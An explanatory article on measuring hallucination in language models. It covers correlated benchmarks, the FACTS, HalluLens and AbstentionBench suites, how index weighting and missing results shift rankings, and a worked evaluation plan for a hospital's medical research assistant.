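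A second benchmark can also show that a score depends heavily on one test's format or grader. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning, hallucinated in only 0.8% of summaries on Vectara's original leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.52% for the same model. FaithJudge adds question answering and descriptions of structured data to summarization, and it gives its grading model examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Because both the tasks and the grader differ, the two rates can't show which difference mattered more. Grading the same summaries with both graders would separate the two effects.

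Using several benchmarks also makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by tuning a model to one test. Private questions help too, and according to Artificial Analysis, 60% of its Intelligence Index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. But privacy only prevents a developer from training on the exact questions. If every private question asks for a short fact, a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar questions without changing how it handles long documents.

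### Why five similar sets are not five tests

Suppose an evaluator runs TriviaQA, NQ-Open and three other sets of short factual questions, all closed-book and graded by the same model. If that grader rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, all five error rates will be too high. Averaging them won't remove this bias, because it raises every rate.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Assume that each benchmark's result differs from the quantity the evaluator wants to know by some error, that these errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of *ρ*. If the variance of one benchmark's error is *σ*², the variance of the error in the average of *n* benchmarks is

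*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average is therefore as informative as this number of independent benchmarks:

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | What five benchmarks are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 independent benchmarks |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Combining similar benchmarks still reduces the random error that comes from the choice of questions. If a model's true error rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points on a test of 400 questions and 0.7 points on five such tests combined. But combining the tests doesn't correct a fault that all five share.

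Evaluators usually can't calculate *ρ*, because that requires knowing the true answer. The correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks shows whether a second test is likely to change the ranking, but it can't substitute for *ρ*, because two excellent tests of the same ability would also rank models alike. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience, so an evaluator who has run one set will learn almost nothing new about the order of the models from the other.

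Evaluators can check how much benchmarks differ by listing where each one's questions come from, whether it supplies a passage, what form the answers take, who grades them and how it scores abstentions. Combining two benchmarks that match on all five points does little more than increase the number of questions.

### Three suites

Google DeepMind released the FACTS suite in December 2025. It has four parts:

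- **Parametric** asks closed-book factual questions.
- **Search** asks questions that the model answers with the help of a search tool.
- **Grounding** asks for long responses based on a supplied document.
- **Multimodal** asks questions about images.

Language models grade all four parts, and the overall score is the simple average of the four scores. The table gives the results for three models at launch, and higher scores are better.

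| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro's average was almost 7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its score for staying faithful to a document was 5 points lower. A company choosing a model to summarize contracts would have had reason to prefer the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same average, even though GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with a search tool.

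The average also drops when a model declines a question or fails to address the request, which accounts for some of the 31 points Gemini 3 Pro lost. The questions were also chosen to be difficult, so the average doesn't estimate how often a user would receive a false answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary for journalists, treats the average as an error rate when it reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time.

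Bang and colleagues built HalluLens partly because they were dissatisfied with TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. They argue that TruthfulQA measures factuality instead of hallucination, that some of its reference answers are wrong, and that its questions have been public long enough to enter training data. To prevent such leakage, HalluLens generates new questions for each evaluation. Some ask for short facts from Wikipedia, some ask for longer answers, and some ask about things that do not exist. HalluLens relies on existing benchmarks to test faithfulness to a supplied text.

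HalluLens uses new questions to make memorization harder, but it does not fully replace TruthfulQA. Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes myths that a model learned in training and repeats, even though these answers mislead users who believe them. An evaluator who drops TruthfulQA for its faults needs another test of widely believed falsehoods, with checked answers and new wording.

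AbstentionBench, released in 2025 by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, tests one behavior, abstention, across 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and Musique. Models should abstain when a question has an unknown answer, a false premise, missing details or outdated information, or when it depends on personal opinion. For some datasets, the researchers removed information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems.

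In a test of 20 models, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, and a carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. One plausible cause is that developers train reasoning on problems that always have an answer, so the training never rewards a model for pointing out that information is missing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones. The finding is still a good reason to include incomplete problems in a suite, because a test of only solvable problems would show the benefit of reasoning training and miss the drop in abstention.

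Adding benchmarks doesn't help much if each one is poorly designed. In a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and about a quarter chose their data at least partly for convenience. The review covers far more than hallucination, but its main recommendations apply here. Designers should define the behavior, choose questions that represent it, and report how much a score could vary by chance.

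### How the total changes the winner

The invented results below show three models' error rates on three tests. The model gets no passage in the first test, a passage containing the answer in the second, and a related passage without the answer in the third, where any answer counts as an error.

| Model | No passage | Passage with the answer | Related passage | Mean | Weighted by use | Average rank |
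|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 4% | 20% | **12.0%** | 8.8% | 2.0 |
| B | 40% | 5% | 8% | 17.7% | **5.9%** | 2.3 |
| C | 10% | 3% | 45% | 19.3% | 15.6% | **1.7** |

Each model wins under one method. Model A has the lowest mean. The weighted figures are for an assistant that always searches before it answers, and finds a passage containing the answer 70% of the time and only a related passage the other 30%. Model B has the best weighted result because its poor results from memory no longer count and it usually detects when a passage lacks the answer. Model C has the best average rank because it comes first in two tests, although by only 1 or 2 points. Ranking ignores the size of those leads and of model C's 37-point deficit to model B in the third test.

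A plain mean gives every test the same weight, so in a suite with four trivia sets and one reading test, trivia makes up 80% of the average. The same problem can occur within a benchmark. Vectara's set has 3,792 simple articles and 3,939 complex ones, so its published rate is roughly an even average of the rates for the two groups. A company that only summarizes technical manuals should look at the rate for complex articles.

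Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Non-hallucination on AA-Omniscience counts for only 5% of the total, half as much as accuracy, so a model with a hallucination rate of 53% instead of 4% loses only about 2.5 points. When version 5 came out, Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points and Argon had 50, a much larger gap. The total is therefore a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about hallucination.

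Counting accuracy and non-hallucination separately can also reverse the ranking given by the net score. Suppose Opus 5.5 answers 66% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 18% wrongly, and Argon answers 48% correctly and 2% wrongly. These figures fit the published results, but other figures would too. Opus 5.5 then leads on net score by 48 to 46. Argon leads in the index by 9.6 points to 9.0, because it earns 4.8 points each for accuracy and non-hallucination, while Opus 5.5 earns 6.6 for accuracy and 2.4 for non-hallucination.

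A combined score can depend as much on which tests are included as on how they are weighted. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the company's index, and attributed Argon's score partly to its fewer hallucinations. Four weeks later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised several of the tests, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. The new gap is therefore not evidence that either model had changed.

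Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, suit tasks with no natural scale, such as judging which of two reports is better presented. If each test counted as one match, model C in the example would beat each rival by two matches to one and have the highest rating. Including Elo ratings in an index requires a conversion that acts as a hidden weight. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, and divides the result by 2,000. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon was 126 Elo points ahead of Argon on this test. With a weight of 15%, that lead is worth about 0.9 index points, and dividing by 1,000 instead of 2,000 would double it.

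An evaluator can avoid these problems by publishing a profile, which lists every result without a total. A reader building a search assistant would see model C's 45% at once. Profiles are harder to turn into a ranking, and readers may pick whichever result they like, so profiles work best with limits set beforehand. If the limit for the related-passage test were 10%, only model B would pass.

A profile is useful even for the top model. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index with a score of 59 and led four of the nine tests, including AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis notes that it did not lead in coding or knowledge work.

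### Missing results

A table of many models and benchmarks usually has gaps. A model may not accept images, or its developer may have withdrawn it before a new test came out. Only selected users had access to Argon and Carbon at launch, and many evaluators therefore could not have tested them.

Averaging only the available results favors a model that hasn't been run on a hard test. If model C had not been run on the related-passage test, its mean error rate would be 6.5%, the lowest of the three models, when the full figure is 19.3%. Counting the missing result as a 100% error rate penalizes the model instead, giving it a mean of 37.7%. It is more informative to calculate what the missing result would have to be for the model to rank higher. Model C would beat model A's mean of 12.0% only if its error rate on the related-passage test were below 23%.

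The fairest ranking includes only models with results on every test, or only tests with results for every model. Estimating a missing score from similar models is reasonable for exploring data, but the model can be unusually bad at that test. Any estimate should be labeled and include a range.

Artificial Analysis grades models that can't read images on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, giving them only the text of the 272 that include images. This is sensible for a buyer who needs to ask about images. For measuring hallucination, a separate score on the 728 text questions would be clearer, because the combined score doesn't separate a lack of knowledge from the inability to read images.

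### A test plan for a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that searches medical papers and answers physicians' questions with citations. The limits in the example plan below are judgments, and the hospital's physicians should set their own before anyone sees the results.

Physicians first write 600 new questions like those they ask at work and keep them private. For each of 300 of the questions, they find one paper that answers it and another on the same drug or disease that doesn't. The assistant then takes seven tests.

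| Test | What the assistant receives | Correct behavior | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | All 600 questions, with whatever its search finds | A supported answer, or an abstention | 1% dangerous answers |
| Paper with the answer | 300 questions, each with the right paper | The paper's answer | 5% wrong or unsupported answers, 15% abstentions |
| Related paper | The same 300, each with a paper that lacks the answer | An abstention | 10% answered |
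| Altered paper | 100 questions, each with a paper whose main result has been reversed | The result as printed | 10% giving the original result |
| Invented subjects | 200 questions about drugs and trials that don't exist, mixed with 200 about rare real ones | An abstention on the invented ones only | 5% of invented subjects described as real |
| No paper | The same 300, with search turned off | A correct answer, or an abstention | None |
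| PubMedQA | Its 500 test questions, with abstracts | "Yes", "no" or "maybe" | None |

The normal-use test matters most because the questions and search results occur in roughly their natural proportions, so its error rate needs no weighting. The other tests help explain the assistant's failures. If the assistant does badly in normal use but well when it has the right paper, the developers should work on the search. The altered papers test whether the assistant answers from the paper it is given or from memory. In the statin study from PubMedQA, for example, the evaluator could swap the two groups' rates of irregular heartbeat and see whether the assistant still reports a benefit. The evaluator must keep the altered papers out of the hospital's real collection.

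Testing the model without the papers shows which questions it can answer from its training. PubMedQA lets the evaluator compare the model with published results, but its questions are old and public, so a good score shouldn't count toward approval. The evaluator should report results on the "maybe" questions separately.

On every test except PubMedQA, the assistant writes a paragraph with citations and puts its main conclusion on a separate line. Physicians ask two follow-up questions on 100 of the normal-use answers to see whether early mistakes carry over into later answers. All tests use the same model version, instructions and reasoning effort that the hospital will use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, so a test at maximum effort could badly misrepresent how a model performs at lower effort.

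A language model from a different company grades each answer. It compares the conclusion with the reference answer, then splits the paragraph into claims and checks each one against the cited paper. An answer with a materially false claim counts as wrong, even if its conclusion is right. Artificial Analysis has a similar rule in its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, where any material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero.

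Two physicians also read all 600 normal-use answers without seeing the automatic grades. They mark dangerous errors and omissions, such as a dosage answer that leaves out a warning about pregnancy. At five minutes an answer, this takes each of them 50 hours. Reading only a sample would take less time, but the limit on dangerous answers is so low that missing two or three could change the decision. For the other tests, the physicians grade a random sample, and the evaluator uses their grades to correct the automatic error rates.

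**Penalties.** The evaluator reports the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with scores at *L* = 1, 3 and 9. The main run uses the hospital's normal instructions. A second run states the penalty in the prompt to test whether a better instruction would make the assistant more careful. An assistant can't pass by refusing most questions, because it may abstain on at most 15% of those for which the right paper is available.

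To measure confidence, the assistant answers each question ten times, and the evaluator calculates the share of answers that agree in meaning with the main one. The evaluator compares this share with the confidence the assistant states, using AUROC to measure how well each ranks correct answers above wrong ones and the Brier score to measure how closely each matches actual accuracy. Both need separate results for questions where the assistant has the right paper, because it may misread the paper the same way all ten times. If it gets only 9 of those 300 questions wrong, the AUROC could have a standard error of nearly 0.1. The hospital should then collect more examples of wrong answers before it relies on a confidence score to filter answers.

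A measured rate could fall below a limit by chance even if the true rate is higher, so the hospital should require 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. For the related-paper test, this allows about 20 answers out of 300, or 7%, instead of 30. For dangerous answers, it allows only one in 600, because with two, a true rate of 1% would still be plausible.

Suppose the assistant answers 510 of the 600 normal-use questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and abstains on 66. A competing product answers 540 correctly and 48 wrongly, and abstains on 12.

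| Product | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 85% | 4% | 81 | 73 | 49 |
| Competitor | 90% | 8% | 82 | 66 | 18 |

The competitor has higher accuracy and a slightly higher net score, but the assistant scores much better when wrong answers are penalized heavily. Suppose the physicians judge 3 of the assistant's 24 wrong answers to be dangerous, including one that recommends doxycycline to a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. Three dangerous answers in 600 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, so the hospital should not use the assistant yet, however well it did on the other tests. After the developers change it, the physicians need to write new questions for the retest, since the developers may have fixed only the failures they were shown.
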